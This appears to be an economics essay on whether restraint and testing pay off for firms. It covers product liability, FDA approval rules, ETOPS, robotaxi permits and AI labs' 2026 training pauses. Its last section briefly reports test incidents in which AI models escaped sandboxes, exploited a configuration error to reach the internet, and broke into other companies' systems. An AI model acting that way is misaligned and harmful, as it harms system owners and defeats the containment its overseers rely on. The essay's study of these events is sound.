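Liability can also make firms hold back products that are worth having. American manufacturers sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. They could be sued over any aircraft they had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined aircraft in 1986 and blamed liability.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 freed manufacturers from most liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old. A new part started its own 18-year period. Manufacturers remained liable if they had hidden a danger from the FAA. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, and Cessna resumed production.

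*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used the 18-year limit to study how aircraft owners behave when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer had fixed each aircraft's design long before it turned 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age must come mainly from owners and pilots. The paper made one comparison before and after the 1994 act, which immediately ended liability for most of the fleet, and another among aircraft that turned 18 later. The probability of an accident fell by about 11% in both. The estimate in the published version was 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

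As a check, Helland and Tabarrok treated the law as if it had passed in 1987 and found no fall in accidents. They also compared 17-year-old aircraft with 19-year-old ones and found a drop of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant. Owners seem to have flown more cautiously once they could no longer expect compensation. They retired more old aircraft and flew less at night, but the survey data on flying are coarse and cover only two years after the act.

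Manufacturers' liability therefore harmed safety by making owners less careful, and it may also have done so by reducing sales of new aircraft. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, calculate that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. People kept flying older aircraft, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000, and some built their own, which crash more often. Liability probably doesn't explain the full 90%, since a recession and a large stock of used aircraft also hurt sales in the 1980s.

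Neither study measured whether the threat of lawsuits had made new designs safer, which is the intended benefit of liability. But they do show that the number of dangerous products a firm sells is a poor measure of safety. When Cessna stopped selling small aircraft, its former customers flew other aircraft that were often less safe.

### Vaccines and the 1986 law

Vaccine makers left the market for similar reasons. In 1982 a television documentary blamed brain damage in children on the whooping-cough component of the DTP vaccine, which also protects against diphtheria and tetanus. Parents had filed nine lawsuits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Later research did not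 support the claim that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage.

Congress protected swine flu vaccine makers from lawsuits for a single campaign in 1976. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a permanent scheme for routine vaccines. A family that believes a vaccine has injured a child must first claim from a federal fund, but doesn't have to prove the manufacturer was at fault. The family can reject the award and sue, but under a 2011 Supreme Court ruling it can't argue that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion.

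The act helped to keep vaccines on sale, but it offers little reward for making them safer. A tax on each dose, now 75 cents for each disease the dose prevents, pays for the fund, and makers with better safety records pay the same rate. In a 2011 dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that neither the courts nor the regulator would now make manufacturers keep improving their designs. Japan introduced a whooping-cough vaccine with fewer side effects in 1981. American infants got one only in 1996, after several years of heavy litigation and a decade of legal protection, so neither looks like a strong incentive to develop safer vaccines.

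Liability can also make suppliers withdraw. In the early 1990s, patients sued DuPont over jaw implants that another company had made with a few cents' worth of its Teflon. DuPont and other firms then restricted sales of plastics for permanent implants, because they earned so little from these sales that even a small risk of being sued outweighed the profit. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found that patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices.

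### How much product liability adds

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new products. Higher liability went with more innovation at low and moderate levels, presumably because firms tried to design out the faults that led to claims, but with less innovation at very high levels. For the average firm in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The result covers innovation in general, so some of the extra research may have had little to do with safety, and other differences between industries may explain part of the result.

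The makers of small aircraft and vaccines in the 1980s were probably past that point. Their liability was large relative to their sales, and they were more likely to stop selling a product than to redesign it. Merck, by contrast, could pay the Vioxx settlement from less than a year's profit.

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell doubt that liability is worth its cost even for ordinary products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they argue that liability adds little for widely used products because firms already have good reason to make them safe. Customers will desert a firm after bad publicity, and regulators will enforce their standards. Liability also generates about a dollar of legal costs for every dollar that victims receive, and many victims already have insurance. They reviewed studies of small aircraft, cars and the DTP vaccine and found no good evidence that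 lawsuits had made any of them safer.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that a lack of evidence for a benefit does not show that there is none. Regulators are often short of staff and information, and customers may learn of a danger only because somebody sued. A later case supports them. NHTSA twice decided not to formally investigate airbags that had failed to inflate in small General Motors cars. In 2013 an engineer working for a bereaved family's lawyer discovered that GM had quietly changed an ignition switch that could cut power to the airbags. GM recalled 2.6 million cars the next year, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

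The airline studies also weaken one of Polinsky and Shavell's premises, since passengers soon return to an airline after a crash. But those studies concern a product that is already very safe, and the two lawyers' reply does not show that the benefits of litigation exceed its costs. The disagreement is about how much buyers and regulators would know without lawsuits.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability is more useful where those other pressures are weak. A new or specialised product may have no regulator who understands it and no record that buyers can check. Bystanders can't protect themselves by choosing another seller. GARA made a similar distinction. It barred people aboard an old aircraft from suing its manufacturer over a crash, but not people on the ground.

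## Market access earned by testing

Damages and lost customers punish a firm only after its product has hurt someone. An approval rule applies earlier, keeping each firm's version of a product off the market until that version passes a test.

### What a common test changes

Suppose two companies have similar medicines and a thorough trial takes two years. If the trial is optional, a company that runs it loses two years of sales to a rival that skips it. Requiring the trial by law removes that advantage, though a company can still get ahead by starting its trial earlier.

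A firm can even lose its lead through sloppy testing. Leonard Sacks and colleagues (2014) found that the FDA approved only half of 302 new drugs on their first application between 2000 and 2012. The drugs it approved on a later attempt reached the market a median of 435 days late. Some first applications failed because companies tested the wrong dose or measured the wrong outcome, mistakes that a more careful trial might have avoided.

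A firm shows restraint when it tests for longer than the law requires, not when it merely waits for approval, but its competitors don't have to wait with it. Lawmakers can reward the extra testing with exclusivity, a period in which the law keeps competing versions off the market. They can also offer staged permission, a licence that allows more as a firm builds up a good safety record.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

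From 1938, American companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. But an application took effect automatically, normally after 60 days, unless the agency objected. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly told Merrell that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She had not approved the drug by November 1961, when its German manufacturer withdrew it because of reports of malformed babies.

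Thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 Americans had taken it in an unregulated trial. Senator Estes Kefauver had already held hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence behind many medicines. Thalidomide gave Congress the chance to act, according to a history published by the FDA.

The Kefauver-Harris amendments of October 1962 required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA had 180 days to evaluate an application, and nobody could sell the drug until the agency approved it. Congress thus went well beyond the problem that had alarmed the public. Kelsey had used the old safety rule to keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies, and the main new requirement was aimed at ineffective drugs.

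That requirement helped companies with effective drugs, because competitors with untested drugs could no longer take their customers through advertising alone. But it gave them no reason to keep testing after approval, and approval did not prevent the harm from Vioxx.

### Six months of exclusivity for testing in children

Doctors may prescribe a drug to children even if the manufacturer has tested it only in adults. For a long time, only about a quarter of drugs on the American market had enough data to support instructions for use in children. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to run more studies, but few did.

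In 1997, Congress began rewarding drug companies for testing their drugs in children. The FDA sends a company a written request that specifies the trials it wants. If the company completes them, it gets another six months before generic copies can compete with the drug. The extension covers the drug's adult sales too, which are usually far larger than its sales for children.

*Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) examined whether the reward was proportionate. It covered nine of the 59 drugs whose results companies submitted from 2002 to 2004, one from each of nine areas of medicine. The researchers used databases of trial contracts to estimate the cost of each drug's trials, then estimated the after-tax profit from six more months without generic competition.

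The median net return was $134.3 million, and the trials cost a median of about $10.4 million after tax. Returns ranged from a loss of $8.9 million on a drug for bacterial infections to a gain of $507.9 million on one for acid reflux, almost 74 times what its trials had cost.

These figures overstate the typical return. Five of the nine drugs had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 13 of the full 59. The median of the 59 sold about $181 million a year. Six months of those sales would bring in about $28 million, on the same assumptions about discounts, profit margins and tax. Subtracting the median trial cost leaves $18 million, or less after allowing for the wait before the extension begins. Li and colleagues also left out some expenses, such as developing a liquid form of a drug for small children.

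Critics, including the campaign group Public Citizen, called the programme a windfall for drug companies. Patients and health insurers pay for it by buying the branded drug for six more months, and the size of the payment depends on the drug's sales, not on the cost or value of the trials. Cutting the extension to three months would have reduced the median net return to $64 million, still several times the cost. But it would have increased the loss on the antibiotic, and companies might have stopped testing drugs like it. Payments closer to each trial's cost would avoid both problems, though the government would have to check what companies spent.

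More recent figures support the complaint. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (2024) covers four drugs whose manufacturers earned between $42 million and $741 million each from the extension. The companies spent an average of $39 million per drug on the trials. The Children's Oncology Group, a research network, ran nine of the 12 trials. Only one of the four drugs gained approval for use in children.

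KEI (2023), a group that campaigns on drug prices, points out that companies collect the reward whatever the trials find. That is a strength in a way to pay for testing, because a company paid only for favorable results would have a reason to avoid trials that might go badly. Among the 59 drugs, the studies showed that 12 did not work in children and added new safety information for nine. Trials done for exclusivity also supplied most of the evidence that some antidepressants increase suicidal thinking in young people.

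Exclusivity does well on most of the five tests for a reward. The regulator specifies the work in advance and can see whether the company has done it. The reward is large, and the government can't easily take it back. But the reward can arrive late, and one company in the sample faced a wait of nearly eight years. Exclusivity also rewards care but not restraint, since the drug stays on sale throughout the trials and a company gains nothing extra by keeping it away from children in the meantime.

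### Thalidomide returns under control

In July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. The manufacturer, Celgene, could sell it only through a system that registered every doctor, pharmacy and patient. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception. Pharmacies could supply no more than 28 days of the drug at a time.

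Few Americans have leprosy, but doctors soon began prescribing thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and the FDA approved that use in 2006. Celgene's sales of the drug exceeded $400 million that year. Celgene sold thalidomide's successor, Revlimid, under similar controls, and that drug later earned more than $12 billion in a year.

The controls limited who could receive the drug, but without them Celgene could not have sold it at all. Limited release was profitable here because the patients who needed the drug were easy to identify and their insurers would pay a high price. A company that earns its money from millions of casual users would lose much more revenue under the same restrictions.

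Celgene also used the controls against competitors. To win approval, a generic drug maker must show that its copy behaves like the original, so it needs samples of the original. Ordinary wholesalers couldn't supply thalidomide, and Celgene refused to sell samples to the generic company Mylan, citing safety, even after the FDA indicated it would allow such sales. Mylan sued in 2014. Celgene denied acting unlawfully and paid $62 million to settle in 2019.

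Celgene had patented the distribution system, so a rival that copied the required safeguards risked a lawsuit. The patent office later cancelled key parts of those patents, ruling them obvious. In December 2019 Congress gave generic companies a right to sue for samples. A safety restriction that only the seller administers can thus create a monopoly, which gives the seller a reason to exaggerate the danger.

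### Vouchers that reward speed

Congress created priority review vouchers in 2007. A company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher for a faster FDA review of another drug, with a target of six months instead of ten. Congress later extended the scheme to rare childhood diseases and to defences against biological and other attacks.

A company can sell its voucher, and prices have ranged from $67.5 million to $350 million. If a drug earns $900 million a year, starting sales four months earlier brings in $300 million sooner, so a buyer with a promising drug may find even a high price worthwhile.

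The voucher rewards a company with a shorter wait, which is the opposite of paying for delay, but the drug still needs the same evidence. The voucher may also put pressure on reviewers. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, although the FDA disputed their data.

### Flying farther from an airport

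Aviation regulators have found a way for firms to earn money while proving that a product is safe. In 1953 American rules barred two-engine airliners from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. At the time, piston engines failed about once every 4,000 hours. Jet engines proved much more reliable, but the rule still forced two-engine jets to take indirect routes over oceans.

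Extended operations (ETOPS) rules let airlines fly progressively farther from diversion airports. An aircraft and its engines need a record of few in-flight shutdowns, usually over at least 250,000 engine hours. Each airline must also show that it can maintain the aircraft and train its crews. The table combines conditions from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) with the history in DeSantis's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (2013).

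| Limit | Introduced | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Airline's experience | What airlines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1953 | No set rate | None | Routes near land |
| 75 minutes | 1977 | No set rate | No minimum | Caribbean routes, and a slightly shorter Atlantic crossing |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 | 12 months with the aircraft | More direct Atlantic routes |
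| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes | Hawaii from the mainland, and more choice of diversion airports |

The stricter engine standard more than offsets the longer flight on one engine. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the remaining engine has about a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a two-hour diversion. At 0.02, the chance of it failing during a three-hour diversion is about one in 17,000. These estimates hold only if the engines fail independently, which they may not if a mechanic has made the same mistake on both, so the rules include special procedures for maintaining them.

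The first step, a 75-minute limit, shortened the route by only 76 nautical miles when TWA flew a Boeing 767 from Boston to Paris in February 1985. But the 767 burned about 7,000 pounds less fuel an hour than the three-engine aircraft that usually flew the route.

Two-engine aircraft also made routes with fewer passengers profitable. DeSantis reports that a flight from St Louis to Paris cost $56,000 in a 370-seat Boeing 747 and $30,000 in a 190-seat 767. With 190 passengers, that is $295 each in the 747 and $158 in the 767. By April 1992, ETOPS flights made up a third of North Atlantic crossings.

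Airlines also found that reliability saved money. At a 1991 seminar, airline staff put the average cost of an in-flight engine shutdown at $850,000, more than a typical airliner's annual profit of $639,000. United Airlines adopted some of the ETOPS maintenance practices on its four-engine 747s, which didn't need them, and had far fewer shutdowns.

Manufacturers could gain or lose orders because of their safety records. Qantas chose a General Electric engine with a longer record because Pratt & Whitney's PW4000 had not yet flown enough hours for ETOPS and the airline didn't want to wait another year. But rewarding a long record also gives firms a reason to start selling early, since that is the quickest way to build one.

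Boeing faced the same problem with the 777, a large two-engine aircraft meant for long ocean routes. Airlines would not buy it if they had to fly it for two years before using its full range. Boeing persuaded the FAA to replace the years of service with more thorough design work and testing before delivery, and the 777 received 180-minute approval before it entered service in 1995. European regulators limited the plane to 120 minutes for the first year, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

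ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the rate of engine shutdowns fell by more than half. DeSantis argues that no ETOPS flight has crashed because of a danger the rules were meant to prevent. Engines would have improved anyway, so the rules don't explain all of the improvement, but United's experience with its 747s suggests that the maintenance requirements helped.

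The early rules had weaknesses. A review that the FAA commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1987 found no clear statement of how regulators were assessing the risk. It also found that strong headwinds could lengthen a 120-minute diversion by 20% or more, making it longer than the cargo hold's fire protection would last. The FAA at first refused to release the review to the pilots' union.

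ETOPS rewards a gradual launch better than any of the schemes for cars or drugs, because an airline normally has to spend a year on shorter routes to qualify for longer ones, and a careless rival can't skip that year. The FAA also keeps monitoring the worldwide rate of engine shutdowns after approval and can withdraw permission from an aircraft whose engines become unreliable, so an airline still has something to lose after it qualifies for the longest routes.

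### Waymo and Cruise

California permits driverless taxis in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first lets a company test cars with a safety driver, then without one, and finally lets it offer a service to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

In 2022 Cruise, which General Motors controlled, became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, ahead of its main rival, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In August 2023 the commission let both companies charge for rides across the city at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

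On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the video of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise disputed this, but a law firm it hired later blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

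Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. The company later agreed to pay about $2.1 million in state and federal penalties, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on it. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding it, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

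Waymo kept its permits and grew quickly. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*). By September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened its service to anyone with its app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. It expanded further that month (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

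Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July 2026. Its weekly rides in California averaged 288,000 in July and August, about 9% fewer than in June. In September they reached a record of about 357,000, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If the freeway pause caused the dip, Waymo lost relatively few rides by holding back part of its service.

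### What Waymo's safety record shows

Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have had. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, it reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes. This implies that Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is such a small count, the exact percentage is uncertain even if the benefit is real.

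Insurance claims show a similar pattern. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 78 and 26 expected from human drivers. Claims are useful evidence because insurers record them in much the same way whoever is driving.

IIHS independently checked Waymo's record over about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same places, although its rate was higher than theirs in Austin (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Waymo's cars drive only on roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and some safety advocates consider its data incomplete (Hawkins, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*).

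State data for the third quarter of 2026 show 201 collisions in California, or six per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. The state counts any contact as a collision, however minor. But Hubbard also found that 48% of the miles carried no passenger. An empty mile adds some risk without replacing a human driver's trip. If Waymo drives 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger, its 82% advantage per mile shrinks to about 65% per passenger mile, compared with people driving themselves.

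Waymo's caution probably contributed to its success, but money and technology did too. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020. Few companies could have paid for 11 years of development. Cruise was also well funded, so money alone can't explain why it failed, but Alphabet funded Waymo for longer than General Motors funded Cruise. Waymo may also have had better software.

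Luck also mattered, because another driver caused the first impact in the Cruise crash. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses, but it kept operating, perhaps because no comparable injury had occurred and regulators trusted it more than they had trusted Cruise.

Two companies are too few to show how much each factor contributed. The case is stronger evidence that revocable permits punish a firm for hiding a failure than that they reward a slow launch, since Waymo increased its weekly rides 25-fold in two years. California's permits still stopped Cruise from using its early lead to stay ahead after regulators lost confidence in it.

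### The cost of delayed benefits

The main objection to making firms test before they sell is that people may suffer while they wait. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 drug law in a 1973 study. American companies introduced an average of 42 entirely new medicines a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one, but had not reduced the proportion that were ineffective. He put the net cost of avoidable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year, and the cost of weaker price competition at another $50 million.

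Other economists soon questioned the analysis, beginning with McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The number of new medicines had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962, before the law could have had much effect. The thalidomide disaster would also have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. Output per dollar of research fell in Britain too, where companies didn't yet have to prove that a drug worked, but it fell less than in America. The law therefore probably caused only part of the decline.

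The size of the loss also depends on what the missing drugs would have done. Peltzman inferred the value of new drugs largely from how doctors' demand for them changed over time. If doctors could not tell which drugs worked, that method would underestimate the benefit of making companies prove their drugs worked. A 1977 Cato Institute essay described the policy world's response to such studies as "exceedingly chilly".

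These criticisms don't refute Peltzman's broader point that regulators have more reason to avoid approving a dangerous drug than to avoid delaying a good one, even when the delay kills more people. A regulator who approves a dangerous drug may face angry patients and a congressional hearing, but patients who die because a good drug is late usually don't know that it could have saved them.

Companies have less reason to finish testing quickly once they can sell the product. In 1992 the FDA began approving some drugs for serious diseases on preliminary evidence, on condition that the company ran further trials. Some companies took many years to finish them. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the trials be under way before approval.

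Staged permission makes waiting less harmful because customers get some of the benefit while the evidence accumulates. TWA's passengers could cross the Atlantic in a 767 while the airline was qualifying for longer routes. But each step can still be too slow. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than with human drivers. If they are right, and Waymo's cars would have replaced human driving mile for mile, a delay that prevents 100 million miles of their driving leads to about 300 more injury crashes. Regulators in 2020 could not have known that, and could have learned it only by letting some of the cars onto the road.

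## What recent delays by AI developers have earned

OpenAI voluntarily released GPT-2, an early text-writing model, in stages over about nine months in 2019 because it feared that people would misuse the full version. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic held back far more capable models and paused some model training. No law or contract promised either company a reward, so any gain had to come from investors, staff and customers.

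### What the companies held back

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if a model reached a set level of ability and the company could not be certain it was safe. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Anthropic said in April that it would not release its new Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo. It supplied the model to selected organisations instead, giving up the mass market but not all of the revenue.

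Accidents during testing prompted the next delays. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested without their usual safeguards and reached the internet because of a fault in another company's test environment.

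| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Public release of Mythos | No end date |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Release of its Astra model | Less than five weeks from the announcement |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
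| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until October |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused training again. It had resumed training by 23 October, after tightening security and barring internet access, according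 to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. The delay did not follow an accident. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

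A pause on releases reduces sales immediately, but a late start to pretraining does so only if the finished model is also late. Anthropic might make up some of the six weeks in later stages, so t in the waiting condition should be the delay that customers experience. Nobody outside the company can know that delay yet.

One interruption in 2026 resulted from a government order rather than restraint. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, released only days earlier, and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026).

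### What the delays cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI will keep paying for this precaution after the pause ends.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. A delay that ends when such criteria are met is less likely to be idle than one with a fixed end date.

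### The share price as a test

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. On the day Amodei announced the delay, they closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported a gain of roughly 7% when the market opened. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gave 11.4% as the gain at the close, but published that figure at 1:27 p.m. in New York, more than two hours before trading ended.

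Anthropic's trading history was too short to show reliably whether investors rewarded it for waiting. Researchers testing this with an event study usually need several months of daily prices to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market. Anthropic had been listed for only eleven days before the announcement, and the exchange was open on six of them.

Other technology shares were also rising. Around midday, when Anthropic was up 9.9%, the chipmakers Micron and Broadcom were up 7.3% and 4.9%. If technology shares as a whole finished 4% higher and Anthropic's shares normally move in step with them, 11.9 percentage points of its gain are unexplained. That falls to 7.9 points if its shares normally move twice as far. Six days of prices are too few to show which is right, or whether a jump of that size is unusual for such a new share.

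The remainder would not necessarily be a reward for the delay either. Over the weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and Monday was the first chance to trade on them. The essay that announced the delay also proposed federal legislation, which investors may have expected to slow Anthropic's rivals too. Later that day, the heads of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. That may have eased fears that OpenAI would use the six weeks to pull ahead. Some investors may also have read the delay as a sign of strength, since a company about to lose its lead would be less likely to give up six weeks.

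The timing of the gain within the day also suggests that other news mattered. Investors could read about the delay by the time trading opened, but more than half of the gain came after the open. Share prices usually respond to simple news within minutes, though some investors may have needed longer to read an essay of more than 4,000 words.

A better test would pool many delays, as the airline studies pooled dozens of crashes. If Anthropic's shares typically move 5% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, researchers would need about 25 delay announcements to detect an average effect of 2%. They would also check rivals' shares, which should rise if a delay makes a company lose its lead.

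OpenAI's August pause can't add a share-price reaction to the sample, because the company had no listed shares at the time. Heath (2026) wrote then that it was "hard not to imagine a strong market reaction" if a listed company had done the same. The reaction to Anthropic's delay is at least weak evidence that investors don't regard a six-week delay as a disaster, but it doesn't show that they would reward a longer one.

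### Race to the Top

Amodei expects rewards to come from other people as well as investors. He calls his theory the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. It means setting an example that rivals have a commercial reason to follow. The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Talented staff, customers and journalists favour a company that acts responsibly.
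2. Rivals notice what they are losing and understand why.
3. They adopt the same practices to win it back.
4. The safety gained outweighs any speed that Anthropic adds to the race by competing in it.

The best evidence on whether restraint attracts staff comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in it.

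This is plausible, but it is an interested party's recollection, without a count of how many recruits gave such reasons or a record of which practices they named. Mowshowitz (2026), who is generally sympathetic to this part of the argument, points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices were the deciding factor. Rivals may then overestimate how much those practices help with recruiting.

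A delay may also help a company keep its staff. When OpenAI paused training in August, four senior people who had worked on safety, ethics or the future of AI had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If replacing a senior researcher cost a company $10 million in pay and lost work, a delay that kept 20 of them would be worth $200 million, equal to the shortfall in the worked example. But the four departures don't show how many others would have left, and Anthropic has lost safety researchers too.

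There is less evidence from customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched Astra after the delay, demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The delay hadn't driven customers away. That supports the idea that buyers who have to wait a few weeks mostly buy later, but Astra's customers were probably paying for a better model, not for the extra testing.

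Anthropic's app also rose to the top of Apple's download chart early in 2026, after the company refused demands from the Pentagon, but those customers were rewarding a political stand rather than a delay. Sales to businesses are a poor test of whether customers reward caution, because companies also choose models for their ability, price and reliability. A convincing study would compare similar customers before and after a delay, or ask buyers to choose between suppliers that differ only in their caution.

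Press coverage is not a dependable reward either. OpenAI's talk of slowing down drew mockery in Siddiqui's headline about its "pinkie promises."

### Whether rivals copied one another

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in the summer of 2026, but not in the order the theory suggests. On 14 August Anthropic, which has the more cautious reputation, said that the safeguards in its risk report made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI announced its pause four days later. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training for several weeks after the July incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

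Anthropic's pause may therefore have begun before OpenAI announced its own. The simplest explanation is that both companies paused because they had just seen their models break into other people's computers. A shared scare can lead companies to act alike without copying each other, much as the Three Mile Island accident led nuclear plant owners to inspect one another's plants.

Embedding evaluators is a better example of a practice that spread. These outside experts work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to the practice in September, and a White House accord later that month recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But the government helped spread the practice, and admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a model.

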